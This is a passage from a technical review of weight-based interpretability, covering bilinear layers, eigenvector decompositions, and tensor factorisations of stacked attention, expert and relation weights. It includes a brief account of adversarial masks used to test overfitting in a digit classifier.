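In a bilinear layer, the joint effect of two inputs doesn't depend on any third input. The joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is the output when both are 1, minus the two outputs when only one of them is 1, plus the output when both are 0. For output $i$, this always equals $B_{i12}+B_{i21}$. For ReLU$(x_1+x_2-x_3)$, the same calculation gives $2-1-1+0=0$ if $x_3=0$, but $1-0-0+0=1$ if $x_3=1$. No table of pairwise interactions can describe this function, because $x_3$ changes how $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact.

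Sharkey describes the difference between ReLU and bilinear layers through a "modifier vector" $m(x)$ that multiplies a linear function of the input. For a ReLU layer, $m(x)$ consists of zeros and ones, and the only general way to find it is to run the layer. For a bilinear layer, $m(x)$ is $Lx$, which is linear in $x$. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a ReLU network geometrically, as dividing its input space into regions and applying a different linear map (plus a constant) in each.

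Ordinary gated layers apply a function such as Swish to one of their two factors. Swish is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. No polynomial can approach zero in one direction and grow in the other, so no tensor of any order represents these layers exactly. Tarasov and colleagues mention that one can still stack a gated layer's three matrices into an array, but the layer's computation doesn't use the index that labels the matrices.

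### Reading one output direction at a time

The main method for reading the tensor turns it into a symmetric matrix:

1. Choose an output direction $u$, such as the unembedding vector of a token or an image class.
2. Form the interaction matrix $Q = \sum_i u_i B_{i::}$ and make it symmetric. If $d_h$ is column $h$ of $D$, and $l_h$ and $r_h$ are the matching rows of $L$ and $R$, written as column vectors, this is $\tfrac12\sum_h (u\cdot d_h)(l_hr_h^\top + r_hl_h^\top)$.
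3. Compute the eigenvectors $v_m$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_m$ of $Q$, so that
$$u\cdot y = x^\top Q x = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(v_m\cdot x)^2.$$
4. Inspect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

The sum is exact and has no cross terms between eigenvectors. A term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output along $u$, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. Since $Q$ is symmetric, keeping the terms with the largest $|\lambda_m|$ gives its best low-rank approximation. As with singular values, this ranking doesn't account for how strongly real inputs point along each eigenvector.

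Squaring also removes the sign of $v_m\cdot x$, so inputs along $v_m$ and $-v_m$ have the same effect. A single eigenvector can therefore respond to two opposite patterns, which partly cancel when an input contains both.

The product $y=x_1x_2$ shows what the method does to a simple mechanism. Its matrix $Q$ has eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

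$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

For $x=(3,2)$ the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6. The decomposition is exact, but it expresses the function as a difference of two squares, where a person would say "$x_1$ and $x_2$". If $x_1$ marks a negation and $x_2$ a sentiment word, one term depends on their sum and the other on their difference, and neither makes sense alone. For an input with only a negation, $x=(1,0)$, the terms are $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$ and cancel. Dropping the negative term would leave $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2$, which is nonzero for a lone negation.

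In this case we can recover the original reading. If $Q$ has one positive eigenvalue $\lambda_+$ and one negative eigenvalue $-\lambda_-$, then

$$x^\top Qx = \big[(\sqrt{\lambda_+}\,v_+ + \sqrt{\lambda_-}\,v_-)\cdot x\big]\big[(\sqrt{\lambda_+}\,v_+ - \sqrt{\lambda_-}\,v_-)\cdot x\big].$$

In the example, the two brackets are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the only pair of linear functions with that product, up to scale and order. The brackets are no longer unique in this way when several products are added together. The matrix for $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ has eigenvalues $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the eigenvectors for each value can be any orthogonal pair in a plane, and the matrix doesn't determine which eigenvector for $\tfrac12$ belongs with which for $-\tfrac12$.

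### Digits and clothing

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) first applied this method to trained networks, and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments. Both papers start with small image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The classifiers have a linear embedding, a bilinear layer and a linear output layer. The output layer has a direction for each class, and the embedding weights map each eigenvector back to an image.

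Only a few eigenvectors matter in these networks. In a model with 300 dimensions, keeping only the top ten eigenvectors for each digit, positive and negative together, reduced accuracy by less than 1%. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom curve. One negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. In the clothing model, the eigenvectors mostly respond to particular edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs.

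Some eigenvectors are harder to read. The three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect it to cancel the response to 4s. These two eigenvectors have to be read together, like the two squares in $x_1x_2$. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 had 1s with different slants in its positive and negative regions, an ambiguity that squaring creates.

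The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The eigenvector with the highest average activation often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, so ranking by eigenvalue mostly agreed with ranking by use. These results are reassuring for MNIST, but a language model's inputs vary far more.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task whose answer was already known. The task came from an interpretability challenge to find the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels, which depended on whether an image closely resembled either one particular "1" or that image with its greys inverted. They trained a bilinear network on the same labels and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and the others were near zero, and the leading eigenvector looked like the target image. However, the task suited the method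 unusually well, because a squared dot product responds equally to a pattern and its opposite. The network also needed biases on this task to set its decision threshold.

### Overfitting and attacks built from weights

Networks trained without regularisation had eigenvectors with large values at isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to a few unusual training images. Adding random noise to the training inputs made these values disappear. In the earlier paper, adding noise to the inputs of every layer also raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Dropout, another common remedy for overfitting, did not remove the large values near the edge.

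To check whether the network uses these patterns, Pearce and colleagues turned them into adversarial masks, fixed images that they added to every test image to push the classifier towards a chosen digit. They took the ten top positive eigenvectors and solved for a mask whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine, because adding the eigenvector itself could activate others that overlap with it. They built the masks without training or running the model.

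Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the model misread more images as 3s. For a model trained without noise, the mask still worked when confined to outer pixels that fewer than 1% of images use. This is a causal test of the overfitting claim, since the weakness was predicted from the weights and ordinary test images would hardly reveal it. But shuffling pixels is a fairly weak control, because it also destroys the smooth shapes that a digit classifier responds to. Masks from random combinations of the same eigenvectors would have been a stricter comparison.

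### When there is no output direction

The method above needs a meaningful $u$. Sharkey had suggested analysing the tensor with the higher-order SVD, and Pearce and colleagues use a partial version of it when no such $u$ is available. They unfold the tensor along its output mode only and take the SVD of the resulting matrix. Each term pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix, whose eigenvectors one can read as before.

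One can find the output directions without building the tensor. They are the eigenvectors of $DGD^\top$, where

$$G = \tfrac12\big[(LL^\top)\odot(RR^\top) + (LR^\top)\odot(RL^\top)\big]$$

contains the dot products between the hidden units' symmetric interaction matrices.

On MNIST, the most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. The second direction made a similar distinction for the top stroke. Pearce and colleagues found these results no easier to interpret than those for single digits, but they expect the method to be more useful for models with many outputs. The output directions must be orthogonal, so they can blend mechanisms, as the singular vectors of a matrix can.

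### Small language models

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The MLP receives the current token's embedding plus whatever the attention heads copied from earlier tokens. If the current token has embedding $e_B$ and a head copies an earlier token $e_A$ with attention weight $a$, the score for output token $C$ includes

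$$2a\,e_B^\top Q_C\,W_OW_V\,e_A.$$

This term depends on all three tokens jointly. A one-layer model without an MLP cannot compute such a term, which is why Elhage and colleagues' models couldn't make "keep … in mind" more likely without also making "keep … in bay" more likely. In the TinyStories model, 99 of the top 100 weights for an opening quotation mark in one head combined a speech verb such as "said" or "shouted" with a comma or colon.

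For the output "swim", the eigenvectors at first captured general grammar, such as "love to", that fits any verb. The researchers therefore subtracted the average unembedding of nine other verbs, including "run" and "climb". One positive eigenvector then responded to sea animals as the subject, and one negative eigenvector responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector still responded to both "love to" and putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" also begins "swimsuit". The researchers call these results preliminary, and they labeled each eigenvector by the inputs that activate it most.

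Deeper models need another source of output directions, because later layers also use an MLP's output. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer TinyStories model, they studied an autoencoder feature they call "not-good", which is active on words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". The strongest interactions behind this feature resembled an AND gate. Features for negation interacted strongly with features that promote negative words, but neither group interacted much with itself. When both kinds of feature are active, the layer switches from promoting negative words to promoting positive ones.

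The interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the example $x_1x_2$. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so its effects cancel, but adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. The factorisation above turns these two terms into a product of two linear functions whose directions are about 92° apart. This seems a more natural description of "negation and sentiment" than a difference of squares.

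The two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. The evidence is correlational, so it shows that the two eigenvectors track the feature fairly well, but not what the model would do if they were ablated.

They then approximated other autoencoder features in the same way, and added two larger models with 162 and 335 million parameters. The correlation on active inputs averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and exceeded 0.75 for most features with two. We can learn little about false alarms from these figures, because they exclude every input on which the feature should be inactive.

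The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained autoencoders for different lengths of time on the same layer of the largest model. Training for 16 times as long as the shortest run raised the average two-eigenvector correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The bilinear layer was the same throughout, so low rank depends on the chosen output directions as well as the weights. In the language-model circuits, the interactions came from the weights, but the output directions and the named input features came from autoencoders trained on about 150 million tokens of activations. The claim to find circuits "from the weights alone" therefore fits the image classifiers better than these language models.

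### What a bilinear layer costs

Leaving out the activation function makes a model slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer TinyStories models with bilinear layers, ReGLU (gated layers with ReLU) and SwiGLU (gated layers with Swish, common in current models). The table shows the loss, where lower is better.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
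| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a perplexity about 1.6% higher than the SwiGLU model. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer. Noam Shazeer had earlier found that bilinear layers performed better than ungated ReLU and GELU layers in language models and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Sharkey points out that Shazeer's models had only about 120 million parameters, so the comparison may not hold for much larger ones.

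*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a new activation function because it considers the gap large enough to matter in some settings. The function is meant to match SwiGLU while keeping the weights readable. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) instead describes bilinear transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks, and builds models with bilinear attention as well.

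### Turning an existing model into a bilinear one

Most deployed models use gated layers. Fine-tuning is a possible way to make them bilinear, and it takes less compute than training from scratch, which Tarasov and colleagues say is necessary. In a gated layer that uses Swish, the activation is $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, usually with $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0$ it becomes $x/2$, which makes the layer exactly bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried this fine-tuning on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, using web text from the FineWeb dataset.

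| Model | Validation loss on FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned on 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear, fine-tuned on 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear, fine-tuned on 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The bilinear versions beat the original only because they had trained on FineWeb, which differs from TinyLlama's own training data. When the original was fine-tuned on the same number of tokens, the bilinear model was 0.156 worse. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The resulting model was about 0.05 worse, or roughly 5% in perplexity, than one trained the same way without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion needed few tokens compared with the three trillion in TinyLlama's original training, but nobody in these papers tried it on a larger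 model.

The conversion gives a readable model with similar performance, but Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that it may change the original model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably. They recommend using the bilinear model itself as well as studying it. The bilinear version can only suggest why the original TinyLlama gave a particular answer.

### Approximating an ordinary MLP by a polynomial

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and approximate its MLP layers. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best least-squares linear and quadratic approximations to a one-hidden-layer MLP or gated layer with Gaussian inputs. The quadratic approximation has a three-index tensor, so the eigenvector method applies to it. The formulas are possible because each hidden unit's input is then Gaussian too, which reduces the averages over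 all inputs to integrals over a single variable.

A single neuron shows how good the approximation can be. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, the best quadratic approximation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z^2,$$

which explains 96.7% of the variance. But at $z=-6$ it gives 4.4 instead of 0, so it shouldn't be trusted far outside the assumed distribution. It also works much less well for neurons that are rarely active. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$, which is active on about 2% of inputs, the best quadratic explains only 35% of the variance. A layer with many such neurons could be a poor candidate for this method.

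Belrose and Rigg tested a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial samples with the same class means and covariances as the digits. The exact quadratic solution for these samples required too much computation, because a 784-pixel image has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels. They instead started from the closed-form solution for a simpler distribution and improved it by gradient descent.

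They also tested the linear approximation causally by taking its SVD and removing its ten main input directions from the test images. Removing four directions reduced the original ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits. The original network therefore depends on directions that the approximation found. However, this experiment supports only the linear part, and the interactions are in the quadratic part.

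Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work, and two papers have since proposed ways to measure how well polynomials fit them. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits the best linear map to a layer's real inputs and outputs, then adds a low-rank quadratic term and measures how much more of the variance it explains. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) subtracts the best linear fit from each MLP layer of GPT-2 small and fits polynomials of degree two to seven to the remainder, using 50 principal components of the input. Separating the linear part matters because a polynomial can fit a layer well and still show little about how the layer's inputs interact. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the linear term alone accounts for 73 of the 97 percentage points of variance explained.

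## What appears when many weight matrices are stacked into one tensor?

A bilinear layer's formula gives a three-index tensor directly, but researchers can also build one by stacking matrices of the same shape, with each matrix as a slice. The matrices may come from the attention heads of one layer, different factual relations, successive training steps, or the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel MLPs. Researchers can then use CP or Tucker to look for read and write directions that several slices share. As in the two-mechanism example, this can recover parts that no single matrix determines, provided that the slices contain the same parts.

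### Which coordinates the slices share

Stacking treats row 5 of one matrix as the counterpart of row 5 of every other. This is justified for an index over the residual stream, because all heads and experts in a layer read from the same stream, but not for a head's internal coordinates, because the arbitrary matrix $M$ between $W_O$ and $W_V$ can differ from head to head.

For example, suppose two heads each have two internal dimensions and their $W_V$ matrices are identical. In the coordinates of the plane they read, both slices are the identity, and the stack has a CP decomposition with two terms. If we rotate the second head's internal coordinates by 90° and adjust its $W_O$ to match, the model's behavior doesn't change. But the stack now consists of the identity and a 90° rotation, and it has no CP decomposition with two real terms.

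Stacking OV or QK products avoids this problem because both indices of each product belong to the residual stream. *Tucker Attention* (2026), a design for attention layers with factorised weights, uses a tensor with one mode for heads and one for each side of the product. It also notes that when heads share key and value matrices, any low-rank structure across heads in those matrices is lost once the separate query and output matrices are applied.

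Stacking experts raises a similar problem, because the order of neurons within each expert is arbitrary. Two experts with the same neurons in different orders compute the same function, but their weight matrices look unrelated in the stack. Successive checkpoints of one network are less prone to this problem, since each neuron keeps its index throughout training.

### One set of factors for all heads

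Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TensorLLM*, looked for structure that all heads in a layer share. For each head $h$, they stacked the query, key, value and transposed output matrices into a tensor and fitted

$$(W_h)_{ijk} \approx \sum_{p,q,s} (G_h)_{pqs}\,U_{ip}\,V_{jq}\,Z_{ks}.$$

The index $i$ runs over the residual stream, $j$ over the head's internal coordinates, and $k$ over the four types of matrix. All heads share $U$, $V$ and $Z$, but each has its own core $G_h$. The reasoning is that heads in one layer handle similar kinds of information and specialise within a common subspace.

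Like LASER, the method edits one layer at a time, with settings chosen separately for each dataset. It raised accuracy in all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets, although the loss got worse in four of the twelve. GPT-J's accuracy on questions from Wikidata rose from 51.8% to 68.8%. Compressing only one of the four matrix types slightly lowered accuracy on the same questions, but this comparison changes both the number of compressed matrices and the sharing.

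A fairer comparison applied LASER to the MLP weights throughout and varied only the treatment of attention. Shared Tucker factors beat matrix-by-matrix LASER in all twelve combinations, by 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points. This suggests that a common subspace is a useful constraint, but not what the subspace contains. GPT-J's accuracy on HotPotQA rose by half a point when the method compressed a layer's 67 million attention weights to about 271,000 numbers. Attention in that layer may matter little for those questions, and deleting it would have been a useful control.

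The factor $V$ is especially hard to interpret because it aligns internal coordinates that are unrelated across heads. Even within a head, the coordinates that connect queries to keys are unrelated to those that connect values to outputs. Gu and colleagues claim that their design improves interpretability, but they don't name any factor or test what happens when one is removed.

### Compressing more than one layer

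If the shared factors captured what the heads do, compressing several layers should do little damage. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on consecutive blocks from the middle of GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B. It used the same kind of Tucker decomposition, with ranks of at most 64 for the residual stream, 4 for the internal coordinates and 2 for the type of matrix, so each head keeps a core of at most 512 numbers and its OV matrix has rank at most 4. The table gives perplexity on web text.

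| Blocks compressed | GPT-J, attention only | GPT-J, attention and MLP | LLaMA 2 7B, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.71 | 11.71 | 6.63 |
| 1 | 12.01 | 12.57 | 6.87 |
| 2 | 12.57 | 15.20 | 7.15 |
| 4 | 13.79 | 22.77 | 7.91 |
| 6 | 16.04 | 34.16 | 9.07 |

Compressing one block of GPT-J does little harm, but compressing six raises perplexity by 37% and shrinks the model by only 6.9%. Errors accumulate from block to block, and the average angle between the original and compressed models' residual streams grew from 11.9° after two blocks to 17.9° after six. The combined figures for attention and MLP are less informative about shared structure, because the MLP compression used tensor trains on matrices reshaped into twelve artificial modes.

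Even the good result for one block is weak evidence that the factors describe the heads, because middle layers also tolerate heavy pruning. Early layers are a harder test. Zagitov and colleagues decomposed single layers of LLaMA 2, and for some of the earliest layers this did far more damage than pruning.

They attribute the failures to a mismatch between the shared subspaces that tensor formats assume and the varied representations that models learn. The failures may also come from fitting to squared error in the weights, a criterion they criticise in their own analysis. At these ranks, such a fit could miss a shared subspace even if one exists.

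### What the experts in a layer have in common

The same study examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. In the middle layers, the singular values of the stack's expert mode fell slowly, whereas they would fall quickly if the experts were mixtures of a few building blocks. A fit to $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ gave an $\alpha$ of only about 0.04, so the hundredth singular value would be 83% of the first. For the input mode, $\alpha$ was about 0.2, which gives 40%.

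Two decompositions of equal size were compared on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. One kept a separate direction for each of a layer's 32 experts. The other reduced these to 20 directions so that it could use higher ranks in the other modes, and it did worse on every benchmark.

Zagitov and colleagues conclude that the experts aren't interchangeable. The arbitrary order of neurons offers a partly different explanation. The measured singular values come from matrices that take the residual stream as input, so the experts share input coordinates, but each has its own output neurons. Even identical experts could produce a nearly flat expert mode if their neurons were shuffled.

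A matrix method called MoBE performed much better than Tucker on the Qwen model. It writes each expert's matrix as $AB$, where $A$ belongs to that expert and $B$ is a mixture of basis matrices that all the experts share. Each expert can therefore arrange its own neurons, and the experts share structure only on the side that takes input from the residual stream. The results are thus stronger evidence against Tucker's form of sharing than against shared computation in general.

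### Operators that decode facts

Factual relations give a clearer example of shared structure. For many relations, such as city to country, a single matrix and a bias can approximately turn a model's internal vector for the subject (the city) into one from which the output layer predicts the object (the country). *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) studies 47 such matrices for GPT-J, with about 788 million entries in total.

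A Tucker-shaped network replaces the stack with a small three-index core and one projection each for the subject, relation and object. With inner dimensions of 100, 8 and 100, it has about 932,000 parameters. Such networks with fewer than a million parameters decoded the facts better than the separate matrices, which averaged 41% accuracy, and better than low-rank matrices trained one relation at a time.

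Christ and colleagues trained the networks on correct answers and never factored the 47 matrices, so this is not quite compression of the original matrices. They had estimated each matrix from only eight examples. The networks' accuracy was also lower on unseen subjects. On a larger set of 79 relations, it averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

Applying each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation tests what the relations share. The matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, with accuracies of around 65%. Relations whose answers are countries formed another group. The matrices therefore seem to extract a general property, such as the country linked to something, rather than a specific relation. Some overlaps were superficial. For example,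 the matrix for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

The groups partly differed from the ones the researchers expected. Relations about gender split into one group for roles and another for names, and relations about age had nothing in common. This makes the property interpretation more credible, because it shows that the method can produce groups that conflict with the researchers' labels.

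In a further test, the network had to produce the matrix of a relation it had not been trained on. Outside arithmetic, it succeeded only when the new relation was so close to a training relation that their matrices were interchangeable. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", the network averaged 96% on held-out additions and subtractions. These relations lie along a number line, so the network can interpolate between them, which ordinary facts rarely allow.

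Later work supports the idea that models encode facts linearly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes for each relation and tested them on unseen subjects. At the best layer, the average reciprocal rank of the correct answer (1 if it always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. But as *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) notes, most such tests depend on annotated pairs or relation labels, so the tensor's slices depend on which relations the researcher lists.

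The names "country" and "gender" also refer to groups of slices, since Christ and colleagues found them by swapping whole matrices. Nobody has found a direction in the core that encodes gender, removed it from GPT-J, and checked that all the gender relations fail while the country relations still work.

### Experts built from shared factors

Another approach is to build the shared factors into a layer before training it. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), the weights of $N$ experts form a tensor in CP form, so expert $n$ has the matrix

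$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{nr}\, b_r a_r^\top .$$

All experts use the same rank-one parts and differ only in the strengths $c_{nr}$. A GPT-2 model with 256 experts per block needs 57 million MLP parameters in this form, compared with 14.5 billion for separate experts.

The paper tested specialisation causally in image classifiers by setting one expert's matrix to zero and measuring the change in accuracy for each of 1,000 image classes. As the number of experts grew from 32 to 1,024, the accuracy lost by removing an expert became, on average, more concentrated in a single class. The average excluded experts whose removal had no effect.

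A face classifier often misjudged the age of older women. The researchers found which experts were most active on images of these women and adjusted the output whenever those experts were active. Without retraining, this raised accuracy for the group from 55.5% to 86.6% but lowered overall accuracy from 89.0% to 84.7%. The evidence for GPT-2 consists of examples, such as an expert that is active on compound adjectives.

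These interventions act on experts, which are slices of the tensor. Each shared part $b_r a_r^\top$ contributes to many experts, and the paper doesn't interpret or remove any of these parts. The results show that a network can learn specialised experts within a CP structure, but they don't show that the CP terms are meaningful.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, moved away from low-rank experts because the MLP layers they wanted to approximate may not have low rank. In their layers, all experts share one output matrix, and each expert rescales its output coordinates:

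$$W_n = \mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D .$$

If no scale is zero, every expert has the same rank as $D$. For GPT-2, one such layer stores 21,490 experts in about 19 million numbers instead of 51 billion, not counting the part that selects experts. Across 108 layers in four language models, these layers reproduced the original MLPs more accurately than other sparse replacements and were competitive on 34 probing and steering tasks.

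Mathematically, this is still a CP decomposition, with one term per output coordinate. Each term's output lies along a coordinate axis of the residual stream, and those axes have no special status in the architecture. The method's success is therefore little reason to interpret its CP terms individually. The layers are also substitutes trained on 480 million tokens, so a finding about one of their experts has to be tested separately before it can be applied to the original MLP.

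### Weights stacked over learning

Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, stacked the weights of a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back as input at each moment. Each slice is the weight matrix on one trial of a learning experiment:

$$W^{(k)} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_r^{(k)}\, a_r b_r^\top .$$

If $R$ is small, learning changes only the strengths of a few fixed connections between directions. The researchers fitted such networks to recordings from a macaque's motor and premotor cortex while the animal learned to reach against an unfamiliar force. A network with five components predicted held-out activity about as well as one whose weights could change freely from trial to trial.

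Letting the weights change at all altered the explained variance by only about 5%, because most of the variation came from the type of reach. The five components therefore summarise a small learning effect, and their strengths change smoothly over trials partly because the model constrains them to.

The strengths $c_r^{(k)}$ are still the easiest factors to read in these studies. The two components related to the reach target returned to their original strengths after the force was switched off, while three related mainly to timing did not. Pellegrino and colleagues also found low tensor rank in an artificial recurrent network trained on the same task. They proved bounds on the rank that gradient descent produces, which explain why simple tasks lead to low-rank learning.

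This is good evidence that learning can be low-rank, at least for simple tasks. The components' names are based on how their strengths and activity vary with the task. The macaque weights are estimated from activity, so deleting a component would test the fitted model, not the cortex. In an artificial network, one can test a component directly by resetting it alone to its value before learning and checking whether only the predicted skill disappears.

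### Subspaces and core entries

Tucker is most useful for measuring how much the slices overlap. Each of the twelve OV matrices in a GPT-2 layer has rank 64. When they are stacked, the output mode has rank 64 if all the heads write to the same subspace, and rank 768, the full width of the residual stream, if their subspaces are independent. Trained heads will almost never share a subspace exactly, so in practice one would look at how quickly the singular values of this mode fall. A suitable control would randomly rotate each head's output while keeping its singular values. Tucker compares all the heads in a layer at once, whereas the projection kernel compares two at a time.

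There is very little evidence that individual core entries are interpretable. Their values depend on the choice of basis, and none of these studies identifies what an entry means or tests an entry by removing it. Comparing whole cores is more promising. If all heads share orthonormal bases, the distance between two heads' cores stays the same when those bases rotate, so researchers can use it to identify similar heads. Tarasov and colleagues count only "a handful of very recent works" that make multilinear structure itself the object of interpretability research.

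## Can a whole network be read as one tensor network?

A network applies its layers one after another, so to describe the whole computation we join the layers' arrays along the indices through which they pass information, rather than stacking the weight matrices side by side. The result is a tensor network only if every piece is linear in each of its inputs. A standard transformer fails this condition at the softmax, the normalisation and the activation functions, so a tensor network can only diagram its computation or describe a single run. Networks built from bilinear layers can meet the condition exactly, which lets researchers compress or compare whole networks through their weights. Engineers also use tensor networks to factorise one layer of an otherwise ordinary network.

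### Drawing an attention circuit

Graphical tensor notation, which Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, represents each tensor as a shape with one line, or leg, per index. Joining two legs means summing over a shared index, and any free legs are the indices of the result. Taylor gives an example with ten tensors and thirteen indices whose result is a single number. This is easy to see in the diagram, which has no free legs, but it takes a while in ordinary notation because the reader has to match up the letters.

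The diagram also helps in choosing the order in which to contract the tensors. The ten tensors form a ladder with five on each side. Contracting one whole side first creates a tensor with five free legs, or 100,000 numbers if each leg has length 10. Working along the ladder rung by rung never creates a tensor with more than three legs, or 1,000 numbers.

The notation comes from physics and has no symbol for nonlinear steps. Even copying a vector and multiplying the copies together is nonlinear. Taylor therefore draws a bubble around everything that must be contracted before a nonlinear function is applied. Freezing the attention patterns makes the attention layers linear, so they no longer need bubbles.

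For a two-layer transformer without MLPs, Taylor expands the output into ten terms. In three of them the attention layers don't compose, in three they compose once (through the query, key or value), and in four they compose more than once. The expansion is approximate because the second layer's softmax doesn't act on each term separately. The number of terms also grows exponentially with depth, so the expansion is useful only if a few terms account for most of the output, which has to be tested by experiment.

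An induction head shows what the diagrams make clear. After "The quick brown fox … the quick brown", the head should attend to "fox". A previous-token head has already copied "brown" into the residual stream at "fox", so the induction head's score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ includes

$$x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O W_V\, x_{j-1},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the induction head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the previous-token head. In the diagram, these four matrices form a chain between the two occurrences of "brown". If their product is close to the identity on the relevant subspace, the score is high when the tokens match. Taylor built such a circuit by hand and ran it on six random vectors repeated three times, and it attended to the right positions. This shows that the circuit would work, but a diagram can't show that a trained model contains it.

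### A different linear operator for each input

We can also freeze everything nonlinear in one run of the model. Attention patterns and normalisation factors become fixed numbers, and each activation function becomes its output divided by its input, which for an active ReLU neuron is 1 and for an inactive one 0. Every layer is then linear, and so is the whole model. *TensorLens* (2026) describes a standard transformer in this way, as a four-index operator for each input:

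$$y_{ia} = \sum_{j,b} T_{iajb}(X)\,x_{jb}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are token positions, $a$ and $b$ are coordinates of the vectors at those positions, and $X$ is the whole input. Apart from constant terms, an attention layer contributes the sum over heads of $A_{ij}(W_OW_V)_{ab}$. An MLP layer contributes a separate matrix for each position and no terms linking different positions. Contracting the layers' operators gives $T$. For GPT-2's residual stream, $T$ has about 59 million entries with ten tokens and about $6\times10^{11}$ with the full context of 1,024 tokens.

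The operator reproduces the output for its own input, but other operators can too. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ outputs 6 at the input (3, 2), and the row vectors (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1.5) all give 6 when applied to this input. The first assigns all the credit to $x_1$, the second assigns it all to $x_2$, and the third splits it equally. The rule for freezing the nonlinear steps determines which operator results, so an entry of $T$ partly reflects that rule.

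A frozen operator may also fail to predict the output when the input changes. If $x_2$ rises from 2 to 3, the true output rises to 9, while the frozen operator (2, 0) still gives 6. An interpretation of $T$ therefore needs a causal test on the original model, with its nonlinear steps recomputed.

### Bilinear layers joined into a tree

Stacked bilinear layers need no freezing. If the first layer computes $h$ from $x$ and the second computes $y$ from $h$, substituting one formula into the other gives

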